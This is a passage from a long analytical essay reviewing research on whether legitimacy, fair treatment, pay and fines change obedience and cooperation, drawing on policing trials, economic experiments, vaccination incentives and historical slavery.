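In 2001 legitimacy predicted obedience only slightly better than fear did. If the scores followed a bell curve, we would expect someone at the 84th percentile for legitimacy to be at about the 59th for obedience, and someone at the 84th for fear to be at about the 57th. For 2002 the figures are the 56th and the 52nd. Both were weak predictors, perhaps partly because most people claimed to be law-abiding. The average in 2001 was 5.3 on a six-point scale, which left little variation to explain.

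Legitimacy was better at predicting whether people would help the police. This is close to what we have called cooperation, because nobody can easily punish a resident for failing to mention what she saw from her window. We would therefore expect fear to matter least here, and it had no measurable effect in 2001, although it did in 2002. But these answers concern what people would do, and telling an interviewer that you would join a neighbourhood watch is easier than joining one.

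The researchers also looked for the sources of legitimacy. In 2001 the weight for procedural justice, meaning how fairly people thought the police made decisions and treated them, was 0.62, compared with 0.20 for the police's effectiveness and 0.11 for the fairness of outcomes. Their model explained 73% of the differences in legitimacy, which is suspiciously high. They measured legitimacy by asking whether the police were honest and protected people's rights, and procedural justice by asking whether the police gave honest explanations and respected people's rights. Few people will answer yes to one pair of questions and no to the other. In 2002, with somewhat different questions, the weight for procedural justice fell to 0.35 and the model explained only 33% of the differences.

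Thacher finds a similar overlap between fair procedures and fair outcomes. The New York researchers classed whether the police "treat everyone in your community equally" as a question about procedure, but whether minorities get worse service than whites as a question about outcomes. Other researchers tested statistically whether answers to questions like these fall into two separate groups. They found that some procedure questions belonged with the outcome questions, and some outcome questions with the procedure questions. This overlap makes it hard to know what people mean when they appear to care more about how the police treat them than about what happens to them.

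### Police, courts and tax offices in Africa

Levi and colleagues used a narrower measure of legitimacy, which avoids some of this overlap. They used Afrobarometer opinion surveys of about 23,000 people in 18 African countries, conducted in 2005. Respondents said whether they agreed that the tax department always has the right to make people pay taxes, and answered similar questions about the courts and the police. The average respondent had a 74% chance of agreeing about taxes, 78% about the courts and 82% about the police.

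Levi and colleagues then estimated how these chances varied with people's other beliefs. Averaged over the three authorities, people who thought officials honest and likely to enforce the law were 17 percentage points more likely to accept their authority than people who thought them corrupt and unlikely to enforce it. People who believed the government treated both citizens in general and their own ethnic group fairly were about 8 points more likely to accept it than those who believed it treated them unfairly. People who had never gone without food in the past year, which the researchers used as a sign of good government performance, were 2 points more likely. Perceived fairness made the most difference for the tax department, at 11 points, and the least for the courts, at 6.

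Competence was therefore about twice as strong a predictor as fairness, whereas in New York fairness was a much stronger predictor than effectiveness. The comparison is rough, since Levi and colleagues used more questions to measure competence than fairness. But their measure of competence included the belief that the state would act against tax evaders and criminals, even when they were top officials. People who thought the government could enforce its rules were also more willing to grant it the right to do so. That fits Levi's idea of contingent consent, because people who pay want to know that others can't cheat. Since belief in an authority's rights and belief in its power tend to go together, their effects are hard to separate.

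The survey had no data on whether anyone actually paid tax or obeyed a court, so Levi and colleagues also looked at individual cases. In Nairobi, residents of the wealthy suburb of Karen-Langata sued the city council for failing to show how it spent their money while rubbish piled up and sewage pipes burst. The High Court ordered the council to levy their rates only through a fund that the council and the suburb ran jointly. In China, the state recorded 14,176 incidents of tax resistance between 1987 and 1991, and Levi and colleagues attribute the wider wave of protest to the taxes themselves and to brutal methods of collecting them. Resistance followed bad government in these cases, but the researchers chose them to check their argument, and places where people quietly paid an unfair tax would be much harder to notice.

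### The claim that fair treatment produces obedience

Tyler explains the survey results by arguing that fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate, which leads them to obey it. An officer who acts fairly lets people give their side, decides without bias, treats them with respect and shows that he means well. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, argue that legitimacy influences whether people obey the law at least as much as the risk of punishment does. They accept that deterrence can work, but say that police forces can rarely afford enough surveillance to make punishment likely, while fair treatment is affordable and within their control.

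If the chain holds, fair procedures could also help a government survive hard times, since people would accept bad results from a process they respected. Hamilton suspected that this has a limit. People who are short of food may not be satisfied for long with the freedom to complain about it, and revolutionary leaders tend to talk more about unfair shares than unfair procedures. Tyler's model might apply only to stable, prosperous democracies.

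American police chiefs adopted the idea anyway. Garry McCarthy, who ran the Chicago police from 2011, told his officers to explain each street stop to the person stopped, which he called "selling" the stop. Recorded stops roughly tripled in his first two years. Thacher quotes McCarthy's motto, "It's not what you do, it's how you do it", and objects that it leaves out whether the officer should have stopped the person at all. An officer can politely follow the whole procedure during a stop he has no good reason to make. If this works, the stop gains perceived legitimacy even though it may have no normative legitimacy. Thacher warns that researchers who look only at compliance can't tell appropriate deference from manipulation.

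### Causes that may run the other way

People who think the police are fair also tend to see them as legitimate and to report obeying the law. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that these associations are consistent but do not establish causation. Trinkner, Cohn and colleagues explain the reverse-causation objection in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (2019). People who already accept the authority of the police may see an officer's conduct as fair for that reason, and people who obey the law may come to think well of the police because the police give them no trouble.

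Upbringing could also explain the pattern without any of these effects. Thacher suggests that people who learn early in life to value social order may later both trust the police and obey the law. Self-reports add another possible common cause, because people who want to seem respectable to an interviewer may exaggerate both their respect for the police and their good behaviour.

This argument is older than the research on policing. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* reviews a dispute from around 1990 about whether fair procedures lead Americans to accept unpopular Supreme Court rulings, and concludes that neither side had decisive evidence. Tyler took part in that dispute, and later debated policing with new critics in the Annual Review of Law and Social Science (*Volume 13, 2017*). There, Nagin and Telep argued that it was too early to base reforms on the theory without better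 causal studies. Tyler replied that experiments in other fields support the theory indirectly. According to Thacher, Tyler did not dispute that direct evidence from policing was largely missing.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the evidence again and reached a similar conclusion about crime. They found encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes, and that community policing with elements of fair treatment improves people's opinion of the police. But they doubt that fair treatment will reduce crimes such as theft and assault, which are wrong whatever the law says. They now put more weight on fair treatment as valuable in itself.

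Trinkner and colleagues responded to the charge of reverse causation by adding a vignette, a short fictional encounter with a police officer, to a survey that followed the same adolescents over time. Because they had each teenager's earlier answers about legitimacy and obedience, they could check whether those answers influenced the teenager's judgement of an unfamiliar officer. An experimenter can also vary the fictional officer's conduct and compare its effect with that of the reader's existing opinions. The design is useful for studying how people judge fairness, but it answers only part of the objection. Teenagers might judge a fictional officer entirely by his conduct and still not change their opinion of the police, let alone obey the law more often.

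Tracking people's real opinions over time has produced less support for Tyler. *The process based model of policing revisited* analyses three rounds of survey answers from 617 people, most of them living in high-crime parts of Baltimore. It found little evidence that people who thought the police fair in one round felt more obliged to obey them in the next. Between the second and third rounds, feeling obliged to obey seemed to make people think the police were fair, but this effect was not significant between the first two rounds, so it may be due to chance. The method can also miss short-lived effects, such as a rude officer changing someone's mind for a week, because the next survey may come long afterwards.

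### Fair treatment at the roadside

A randomised trial avoids both reverse causation and common causes, because chance decides who receives fair treatment. In Queensland, Australia, researchers randomly selected some police alcohol-testing checkpoints to use a new script. As Thacher describes it, officers explained the purpose of the checkpoint, told drivers they had been stopped at random, asked for their views on police priorities and thanked them for their time. He reports that the trial found modest improvements in how fair people thought the police were and in how far they said they complied. But drivers have to stop and take the test whatever the officer says, so the trial could not measure whether courtesy made them more willing to do so.

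A Scottish trial based on the same idea did not reproduce these gains. Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, reanalysed the trial and describes a failure of implementation. If the officers didn't deliver the treatment as planned, the result is weak evidence against Tyler's theory. The trial does suggest that a police force can't easily put the theory into practice.

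Pósch combined the Scottish data with a series of online experiments in Britain and the United States. He used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Most of his results fit Tyler's chain, including the step from fair treatment to legitimacy. He also found that one part of legitimacy, a felt duty to obey, affected compliance with the law, while another, *normative alignment* (the sense that the police share one's values), affected willingness to cooperate with them. If the same is true at the warehouse, the clerk's belief that she must follow orders will get the pallets loaded, but she is more likely to report the cracked one if she thinks the firm shares her values.

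Chance decided which encounter people experienced or read about, but not how legitimate they then thought the police were. The technique's estimates therefore depend on the assumption that no unmeasured trait affects both legitimacy and the outcome. The objection about common causes still applies, but only to the link between legitimacy and the outcome.

### Nine months of fair treatment on high-crime streets

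Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, studied the effects of this training on both officers and crime. Telep, one of the critics of 2017, helped design the trial. The researchers sorted 28 officers into pairs with similar backgrounds and randomly chose one from each pair for five days of training, which included role play. The other officers had half a day on tactics for high-crime areas. The researchers also chose 120 high-crime residential streets, 40 each in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned half to the officers trained in procedural justice and half to the others, and both groups patrolled their streets for nine months.

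Observers rode along on 129 shifts and scored the officers' behaviour without knowing which officers had had the training. Interviewers questioned residents before and after the trial. In the table, differences in behaviour and opinion are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

| What the researchers measured | Result for trained officers or their streets | Statistically significant |
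|---|---|---|
| Officers' fairness, as scored by observers | 0.39 higher | Yes |
| Officers' disrespect, as scored by observers | 0.51 lower | Yes |
| Arrests by the officers | Over 60% fewer | Yes |
| Residents' belief that police harass people on their street | 0.47 lower | Yes |
| Residents' belief that police there use too much force | 0.34 lower | Yes |
| Residents' belief that police are procedurally fair | 0.10 higher | No |
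| Legitimacy of the police on the street | 0.11 lower | No |
| Legitimacy of the police in the city | 0.11 higher | No |
| Crime incidents during the trial | 14% fewer | Yes |
| Residents' calls to the police about crime | 9% fewer | No |

The training clearly changed how officers behaved, although the finding on arrests comes from only 28 people. Residents also saw less harassment. The result on excessive force is less certain, because the researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. If they had tested for a difference in either direction, the result would have narrowly missed the usual standard of significance.

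Residents did not come to see the police as more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues write that their findings do not support the model of legitimacy behind Tyler's approach. They suggest that the trial may have failed to show an effect because officers without the training kept answering emergency calls on the same streets. The trained officers supplied only about half of the police time in Tucson and Cambridge and about 60% in Houston. The trial could also have missed effects smaller than about 0.2, but the two measures of legitimacy moved in opposite directions, so there is no sign of even a small improvement.

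Recorded crime fell without the change in attitude that was supposed to cause the fall. It is less certain that crime itself fell. Fewer arrests might have reduced the number of recorded incidents without any change in what people did, but the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group. However, calls from residents did not fall significantly, and neither did recorded crime in the comparison that ran to the six months after the trial.

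### Better manners or fewer arrests

The trained officers were more respectful, but they also arrested far fewer people, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Residents may have reported less harassment because the police left more of them alone. Thacher, writing before the trial's results appeared, thought people care more about what the police do than Tyler's surveys suggest. He cites a study of video recordings of police encounters, which found that the fairness observers saw affected trust much less than the outcome did. He also argues that long-running efforts to win over the public have depended on restraint.

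Thacher's example is the federal agents who enforced liquor taxes in the United States in the late nineteenth century. At first, neighbours warned illegal distillers when agents were coming, and few people would act as informants, witnesses or jurors. The agents could use force on a distiller they found, but they couldn't force a whole district to tell them where he was. According to the historian Wilbur Miller, whose research Thacher uses, the tax bureau eventually got local people to help by pursuing mainly those who knew they were breaking the law, offering clemency and limiting the property it seized.

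The trials provide little evidence about cooperation. The three-city trial counted crimes and calls, and the Queensland researchers asked drivers about themselves. Neither study measured whether people volunteered information they could safely have withheld. The best evidence on that question still comes from surveys of what people say they would do.

### The weakest part of the chain

The three-city trial is good evidence that officers can learn to treat people more fairly. It is less certain that fairer treatment makes people see the police as more legitimate. Pósch's experiments support the idea and the Queensland results are consistent with it, but the Scottish and three-city trials showed no such gain. The claim that legitimacy makes people more likely to obey the law has the weakest support. None of these field trials raised legitimacy and then observed whether people broke fewer laws.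 The evidence is mainly people's reports of their own behaviour, and in New York even those reports were only loosely related to legitimacy.

This doesn't prove that legitimacy has no effect on behaviour, because a trial that fails to change people's beliefs can't show what effect those beliefs have. Researchers can influence residents' beliefs only indirectly, through the officers they randomly assign to streets, and a few months of polite patrols may do little to change an opinion that somebody has held for thirty years.

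All the authorities in these studies could also use force. Thacher notes that the threat of force lies behind even a polite request from a police officer. The officers with five days of training kept their power of arrest but used it much less, and recorded crime did not rise. Police on those streets therefore seem to have been making more arrests than they needed to keep order, but this does not show that they could have kept order without any arrests. In a survey, Levi's quasi-voluntary compliance would look the same as obedience out of duty, since people who comply willingly as long as others face penalties may sincerely say that they obey out of duty.

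Even a sense of obligation may partly reflect fear. A woman who agrees that she should do what the police tell her may mean that they have the right to ask, or that arguing with them would be foolish. Pósch separates these as normative and non-normative obligation, but most of the surveys do not. Researchers could ask more precise questions, or adjust for how likely respondents think they are to get caught, but they would still be comparing people who live under the same police, courts and tax office, all of which can compel anyone who refuses.

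## Experiments with pay, fines and sanctions

Experiments, unlike surveys, let researchers threaten everybody with the same penalty and vary only who imposes it or how people chose it. Economists have also tested how pay and fines affect people who were already willing to help. Some become less willing once money is involved. This effect is called *crowding out*, and where it happens, payment is a worse substitute for legitimacy than one would expect from its price.

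### Elected monitors in Uganda

*Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) studied 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives. The farmers played a *public goods game* in groups of about ten. In this kind of game, the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by holding back. Every round, each farmer got ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and secretly decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally among the group, so a farmer in a group of ten got back only a fifth of a coin for each coin contributed.

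After two rounds, some groups drew lots for a monitor, others elected one by secret ballot, and the rest continued without one. A monitor could spend one of her own coins to take three from a player whose contribution she disapproved of. She had no share in the pot, so punishing people only cost her money.

Over the next four rounds, players without a monitor put in 4.2 coins on average. Those with a randomly chosen monitor put in 4.8, and those with an elected one put in 5.2, which was 9% more than under a random monitor. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), a short commentary on the study, concludes that the perceived legitimacy of an authority determines how well people act in the community's interests. That conclusion is too strong, because randomly chosen monitors produced about three-fifths of the increase that elected ones did.

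Most of the gap between elected and random monitors appeared in the first round after their selection, before any of them had punished anybody. After a random monitor took coins from a player as punishment, the player typically put in about half a coin more in the next round, compared with almost a whole coin more after an elected monitor did so.

Differences between the elected and randomly chosen monitors seem to explain little of the gap in contributions. The monitors whom farmers elected were more often men, born in the village, richer and better educated, but among the randomly chosen monitors these traits made no difference to what people contributed. The elected monitors had also been less generous in the second practice round, putting in 3.5 coins compared with 5.0 for the future random monitors. When Baldassarri and Grossman matched monitors who faced similar contributions, the elected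 ones punished no more players than the others did. They set a slightly higher standard in the early rounds, however, so strictness may explain a little of the gap.

Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, compared farmers' behaviour in the game with their behaviour in their own associations, which could bargain for better prices only if members sold their crops together. Farmers who sold through the association contributed more in the game than those who sold only to middlemen, but the difference was clear only under elected monitors. Members who knew how their association elected its manager were about 12 percentage points more likely to have sold through it at least once in the past season. This doesn't prove that elections made them loyal, because having a stake in the association might have led farmers to learn its rules. Still, selling a real crop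 through the association is closer to everyday cooperation than contributing coins in the game.

### A fine that people voted for

A group that votes for a fine may contain more cooperative people than a group that rejects one. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated this difference from the effect of the vote itself. They had 276 students at Brown University play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a new partner each round. If both players cooperated, they earned 50 points each, and if both defected, they earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10.

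After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine players who defected against a cooperator, which would cut their payoff from 60 points to 48. The computer then either followed the vote or decided at random, and the players learned which. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group had chosen it.

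In the next round, 82% of the fine's supporters cooperated if their group had voted it in, compared with 58% if the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against the fine, how it was introduced made no difference at first (41% and 42%). Some of them became more cooperative a few rounds later, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. Taking both kinds of voter together, Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that a fine increased cooperation by 50 percentage points if the group chose it and by 36 if the computer imposed it.

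The vote may have worked by reassuring people that enough others would cooperate. Even with the fine in place, a player gained from cooperating only if she was at least 94% sure that her partner would do the same. Levi's contingent consent also depends on expecting others to cooperate. To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the experiment with 148 students and told some groups with an imposed fine that at least two members had voted for it. Supporters in those groups cooperated 62.5% of the time, so knowing about the votes explained only about a fifth of the gap.

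But a vote could lead people to expect cooperation without telling them how many others supported it. *The Democracy Effect*, a later analysis, confirmed the result in the same data but found no such effect in a task where people's pay did not depend on how hard others worked. If voting made people feel generally obliged to follow rules they had helped to choose, it should have worked there too. The lack of an effect fits coordination better than obligation, although a dull task may also leave little room for either to change behavior.

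Two other studies suggest that voting does not reliably produce cooperation. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) grouped people who had contributed little in one game with others like themselves. Even these groups contributed a lot under imposed rules with high penalties, but not when they could vote on the rules. *Elections and Collective Action* examines Liberian clans that began to elect their chiefs. Elections did not significantly improve most kinds of collective action, and people contributed less to shared projects and took part in more protests and riots. Elected chiefs have to live among people who voted for somebody else, whereas the Ugandan monitors held office for four rounds of a game.

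### Enforcers who keep the fines

People may also judge an enforcer by what he stands to gain. In the public goods game in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015), one player could choose another to punish after seeing the contributions. The players who weren't punished then chose whether to help or hinder the enforcer. This choice measures legitimacy better than a survey answer because it shows what people do, and it comes from people who aren't the current target.

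In an experiment by Dickson and colleagues, players who could easily see an enforcer's decisions helped him more readily if he drew a fixed salary than if he kept the penalties. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for what the helpers stood to gain. When his decisions were harder to see, a salaried enforcer lost support, but one who kept the penalties did not. A salary seems to increase support for an enforcer only when people can check what he does.

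*Punishment*, a review of research on why people and other animals punish, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from punishing. Players risked losing money in both cases. However, leaders who profited may also have chosen different people to punish, so players might have been responding to how leaders punished as well as to their motive.

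In all these experiments someone could still impose a penalty, so the researchers measured what legitimacy adds to coercion. None of them tested whether legitimacy alone would get people to act.

### A fine that made parents late

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with their children. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks, and then six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, about $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, lateness at these centres rose to about twice its earlier level. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed at that level for the last four weeks of the study. Lateness did not rise at the four centres that never had a fine.

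The formula for deterrence and duty, *c* ≤ *pF* + *d*, shows how a fine could do this. Suppose another half-hour at work is worth 30 shekels to a father, and he would mind keeping the teacher waiting as much as losing 40. Without a fine, he comes on time. If a fine of 10 shekels makes lateness look like a service he is paying for, his guilt might fall to the equivalent of 10. The guilt and the fine then add up to only 20, so he stays at work. When the centre abolishes the fine, his guilt stays at 10, so he has even less reason to come on time. A fine of 25 would have brought him back on time, but the centre would have had to keep it in place.

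Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Parents may not have known what the centre would do about parents who were always late, and some may have feared that it would expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst they could expect was ten shekels a time, and they still knew this after the centre dropped it. On this account, a small penalty is most likely to backfire when it comes from an authority whose reactions people can't yet predict, because those who vaguely feared something worse learn that they face only a small charge.

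Employers can lose goodwill by demanding a minimum as well as by charging for failure. In Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), one player, the worker, received 120 points and could transfer points to another player, the employer. The experimenters doubled whatever the employer received. The employer could insist on a minimum transfer or leave the worker free to choose any amount.

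| Minimum the employer could demand | Average transfer if he demanded it | Average transfer if he left the worker free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12 | 25 |
| 10 points | 18 | 23 |
| 20 points | 25 | 27 |

A demand for 5 points roughly halved what the employer got, because many workers who would have given much more took offence. Some later said they saw the demand as a sign of distrust. With the higher minimum, the least generous workers had to give enough to make up most of the loss. Each pair played only once, so the employer could not explain himself or repair the damage.

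Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues later repeated the two lower settings with 476 students. Their workers also did less when controlled, but usually not by enough to leave the employer worse off. The effect seems to be real but smaller than Falk and Kosfeld found. It would matter most for help that no minimum can cover, such as the clerk walking across the yard to report a cracked pallet. An employer who discourages her from doing that will need to rely more on the no-shirking wage.

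Swiss residents were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site when they were offered money. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports interviews with 305 people in a part of central Switzerland where the site might be built. Of these, 51% said they would accept it. The interviewers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if everyone living there received compensation, which ranged from about $2,000 to $6,500 a year. Support fell to 25%. When the interviewers raised the offer, only one of the people who had refused the first offer changed their mind.

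Some of the villagers may have been willing to accept the site as a civic duty but not to sell their consent. Others may have concluded that a site must be dangerous if the government would pay so much. The interviews can't separate these reasons. The money was also imaginary, so villagers lost nothing by refusing it, and a person who has just agreed to the site out of public spirit may not want to look as if she could be bought.

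### Cash for vaccination and gift cards for blood

When researchers have offered real money and checked what people did, the results have usually been more favourable to payment. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that offered randomly chosen Swedes about $24 to get a first dose of vaccine. About 72% of those without an offer got vaccinated within 30 days of becoming eligible, and the offer raised this by 4.2 percentage points. The researchers paid everyone who got vaccinated after receiving the offer, so roughly 17 in 18 payments went to people who would have got vaccinated anyway. Including those payments, each extra vaccination cost about $430.

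*Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023) tested whether paying people in Sweden to get vaccinated crowded out their own reasons for doing so. Vaccination records showed that people offered payment for a first dose were no less likely to return for an unpaid second dose. Surveys about people's morals, their trust and how safe they thought the vaccine was also ruled out even small harmful effects. This is strong evidence because the offer was assigned at random and the records didn't depend on anyone's memory.

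*Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial that included all 41,548 adults in a medium-sized city. Payment had no direct effect on whether people got a first dose, a second dose or a booster. But the trial also tracked people who received no offer themselves but lived with someone who did, and they were significantly less likely to get a booster than people in the comparison group. They might have resented being left out or decided to wait for their own offer.

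Most other research is closer to the Swedish result. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review, finds little evidence that payment undermines vaccination, and says most studies found an increase or no change. *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage*, another review, puts the increase from cash at 4.2% to 9%. The increase was larger among people who described themselves as undecided than among those who refused. In one of the studies reviewed, more people had a first dose, but no more people completed the course.

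Blood donation used to be the standard example of crowding out. In 1970 the British social scientist Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors would drive away people who gave blood out of altruism. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim tested this with the American Red Cross in *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014). They offered previous donors gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 to attend a local blood drive. The offers increased turnout, and larger cards increased it more. Some of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a different drive or given blood a little later, so the total supply rose by less than the local figures suggest. The cards had no long-term effect on donations.

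Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson had reached a different result in Sweden in 2008. They asked people who had never given blood to take the health examination needed to become donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, but only 30% agreed when offered about $7. When women could give the money to charity, 53% agreed. Payment had no significant effect on men.

Lacetera and his colleagues approached people who had already given blood unpaid, so these donors could accept a gift card without seeming mercenary, as a first-time volunteer might. The charity option also suggests that the women may have been put off by appearing to want the money for themselves, since it let them show that they didn't while leaving the size of the payment unchanged.

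### A tax that nobody enforced

The duty in the deterrence formula is hard to observe because almost every tax authority also punishes people who refuse to pay. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Nadja Dwenger and colleagues, 2016) studies an exception, a local tax in Bavaria's Protestant church. Members owe a small annual sum that depends on their income. The church had never checked whether they paid the right amount or pursued those who didn't. The researchers could see what members owed and what they paid, so they knew who was evading the tax.

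About a fifth of the members paid at least what they owed, even when there was no chance of a penalty. In that case *pF* is zero, and a person who cares only about money should pay nothing. Dwenger and colleagues attribute a good part of these payments to a sense of duty. Generosity alone would poorly explain why some members paid exactly the scheduled amount, since a donor can pick any sum.

The researchers then sent some members letters that introduced a chance of an audit. These members paid more on average than those who got the ordinary letter, and there was no sign that the threat had replaced anyone's sense of duty, as a fine seems to have done in Haifa.

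This is probably the clearest measurement of duty in any of these experiments. About a fifth of the members paid without any threat. The rest did not, although they had chosen to remain in a church that they could legally leave. No authority that needed the revenue could have relied on duty alone. The sums were small, so the share willing to pay an income tax without any threat might be even lower.

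### Why some offers backfire

Very small payments seem to be the riskiest. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, also from 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini sent pairs of Israeli school students door to door to collect for charity. Pairs who received only a talk about the importance of the cause collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who were also promised 1% of the takings, paid from the researchers' own budget, collected 154. Pairs promised 10% collected 219, still slightly less than the unpaid pairs. The offer seems to have changed how the students thought about collecting, and 1% was not enough to make it worthwhile as a job.

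But these studies don't establish a minimum effective payment. Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022), in *Payments and freedoms*, asked 782 unvaccinated Germans whether they would get the vaccine for various sums between nothing and €10,000. The share who said yes increased significantly only at €3,250 or more. In Sweden, $24 was enough to change what people did. The countries and people differed, but the method may also matter, because someone who has just considered an offer of €10,000 may not want to tell a researcher that €50 would persuade her. The same caution applies to the Swiss villagers, whose refusals are the most dramatic case of crowding out but also the least tested.

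What people infer from the offer seems to matter at least as much as its size. Parents inferred from the day-care fine that lateness was cheap, and workers inferred from the employer's demand that he didn't trust them. Schneider and colleagues found no sign that Swedes drew a similarly unwelcome conclusion from being paid. Most Swedes already had good reasons to want the vaccine, and $24 gave the hesitant ones a reason to get it that month. By contrast, a worker in Falk and Kosfeld's game had nothing to gain by being generous, so once she felt insulted, she had no other reason to keep giving.

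It also matters whether the payer will need the same people again. A clinic that pays for one injection can confirm that it took place, and gets what it paid for even if the patient never returns. The same is true of the haulier who gives the clerk £200 to release a shipment. Losses tend to appear outside the paid act, as they did among the parents in Haifa after the fine ended and among the relatives of the Germans who got an offer. Someone who wants a single act can often ignore such losses, but an employer or a government can't, because it has to keep dealing with the same people.

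Few researchers have followed people for long enough to find out how large those losses become.

| Study | What people had to do | How long the researchers followed them |
|---|---|---|
| Baldassarri and Grossman | Put coins in a common pot | Four rounds after the groups got a monitor |
| Dal Bó and colleagues | Cooperate with a partner | Ten rounds after the vote, in a session of about half an hour |
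| Falk and Kosfeld | Transfer points to an employer | One decision |
| Frey and Oberholzer-Gee | Say whether they would accept a waste site | One interview |
| Gneezy and Rustichini, on day care | Fetch their children on time | 20 weeks, including four after the fine ended |
| Campos-Mercade and colleagues | Get a first dose | 30 days |
| Schneider and colleagues | Get a second dose without pay | Until the second dose was due |
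| Ternovski and colleagues | Get vaccinated | From the first dose to the booster |
| Dwenger and colleagues | Pay a church tax | One year's bill |

Only the day-care study followed people who had to do the same thing every working day, and it is also the clearest case of lasting damage. Just six centres charged the fine, which is too few to show that payment and penalties fail whenever a task continues. Wages are a counterexample, since most people work for money for decades and many do their work carefully. But a wage is part of the arrangement from the beginning, whereas the parents in Haifa already had an understanding with the teachers about collecting their children, with no money involved, before the fine was introduced.

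## The historical record of rule and labour without consent

The day-care study in Haifa lasted 20 weeks, whereas classical Roman slavery lasted about six centuries and Stalin's labour camps more than two decades. Historical records can therefore show, as experiments can't, how long people will keep working or fighting for an authority whose right to direct them they don't accept. They may do so for generations if they can't escape. How difficult and expensive this is for the authority depends largely on the kind of work it wants and how much supervision that work needs.

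### Effort under threat, care for a reward

Some slaves worked under the whip, while others earned bonuses and bought their freedom. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, traced this difference to the work they did. Jobs require effort and care in different proportions. Carrying ore is mostly effort, which an overseer can see, and frightened people can carry a great deal. Pruning a vine is mostly care. Fear makes people anxious and clumsy, and a slave who hates his master can ruin the vine without anyone noticing until the harvest. Fenoaltea therefore expected masters to rely on threats for work like carrying ore and to offer rewards for work like pruning.

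At Potosí, a silver mine in what is now Bolivia, forced workers carried and ground the ore, but the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. Slave miners in Colombia's Chocó region seem at first to contradict the theory, because they gained their freedom unusually often. Fenoaltea replies that they were separating gold from loose deposits, which takes more care than strength. He may be right, but knowing that masters rewarded these miners may have influenced his decision to classify their work as careful.

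Fenoaltea's comparison of crops is less open to this objection because it uses prices. In 1860, a slave in the American South worked with about $200 worth of property that a careless or spiteful person could damage, which was a quarter of the price of an average slave. On a Roman vineyard, the work put into planting the vines was worth about as much per slave as the slave himself. Fenoaltea thinks this difference is why slave gangs were more efficient on American plantations than on Roman ones.

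Ordinary plantation slaves in the American South could hardly ever buy their freedom. The economist John Moes cited two planters who allowed it, but Fenoaltea found that both were almost certainly the same man, John McDonogh of New Orleans. McDonogh's slaves made bricks and built fine houses. He also turned down $5,000 for a slave who could buy his freedom for $600, so profit was probably not his only motive.

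Dari-Mattiacci, in *Slavery and Freedom*, explains the same pattern without appealing to anxiety. A threat that works takes the master little effort, because he never has to carry it out. But if he often misjudges who has worked well, he has to threaten something worse and will often inflict it on the wrong person. Beatings also injure a slave he may have paid a lot to buy or train.

An invented example shows how quickly these losses grow. Suppose careful work causes a slave 9 units of discomfort, and the master loses 2 units through lost work and injury for each unit of punishment.

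| | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the master blames a careful worker | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that he blames a careless worker | 95% | 60% |
| Punishment or reward needed to make care worthwhile | 10 | 45 |
| Master's average cost per careful worker if he punishes | 1 | 36 |
| Master's average cost per careful worker if he rewards | 9.5 | 27 |

On the simple task, care cuts a worker's chance of punishment by 90 percentage points, so a punishment of 10 is enough, and only 5% of careful workers suffer it. On the complex task, care cuts the chance by only 20 points, so the punishment has to be 45, and 40% of careful workers suffer it. Rewards have to grow just as much, but a reward given to the wrong worker doesn't injure anybody.

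Fenoaltea and Dari-Mattiacci make similar predictions about most jobs, so it is hard to decide between them from the historical record. They differ about the effect of better surveillance. In Dari-Mattiacci's theory, masters struggle to use threats where they can't tell who worked well, so better monitoring should let them use threats for more kinds of work. Fenoaltea's theory is that fear makes people clumsy, in which case watching them more closely should not help much.

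### How Roman and American slavery lasted

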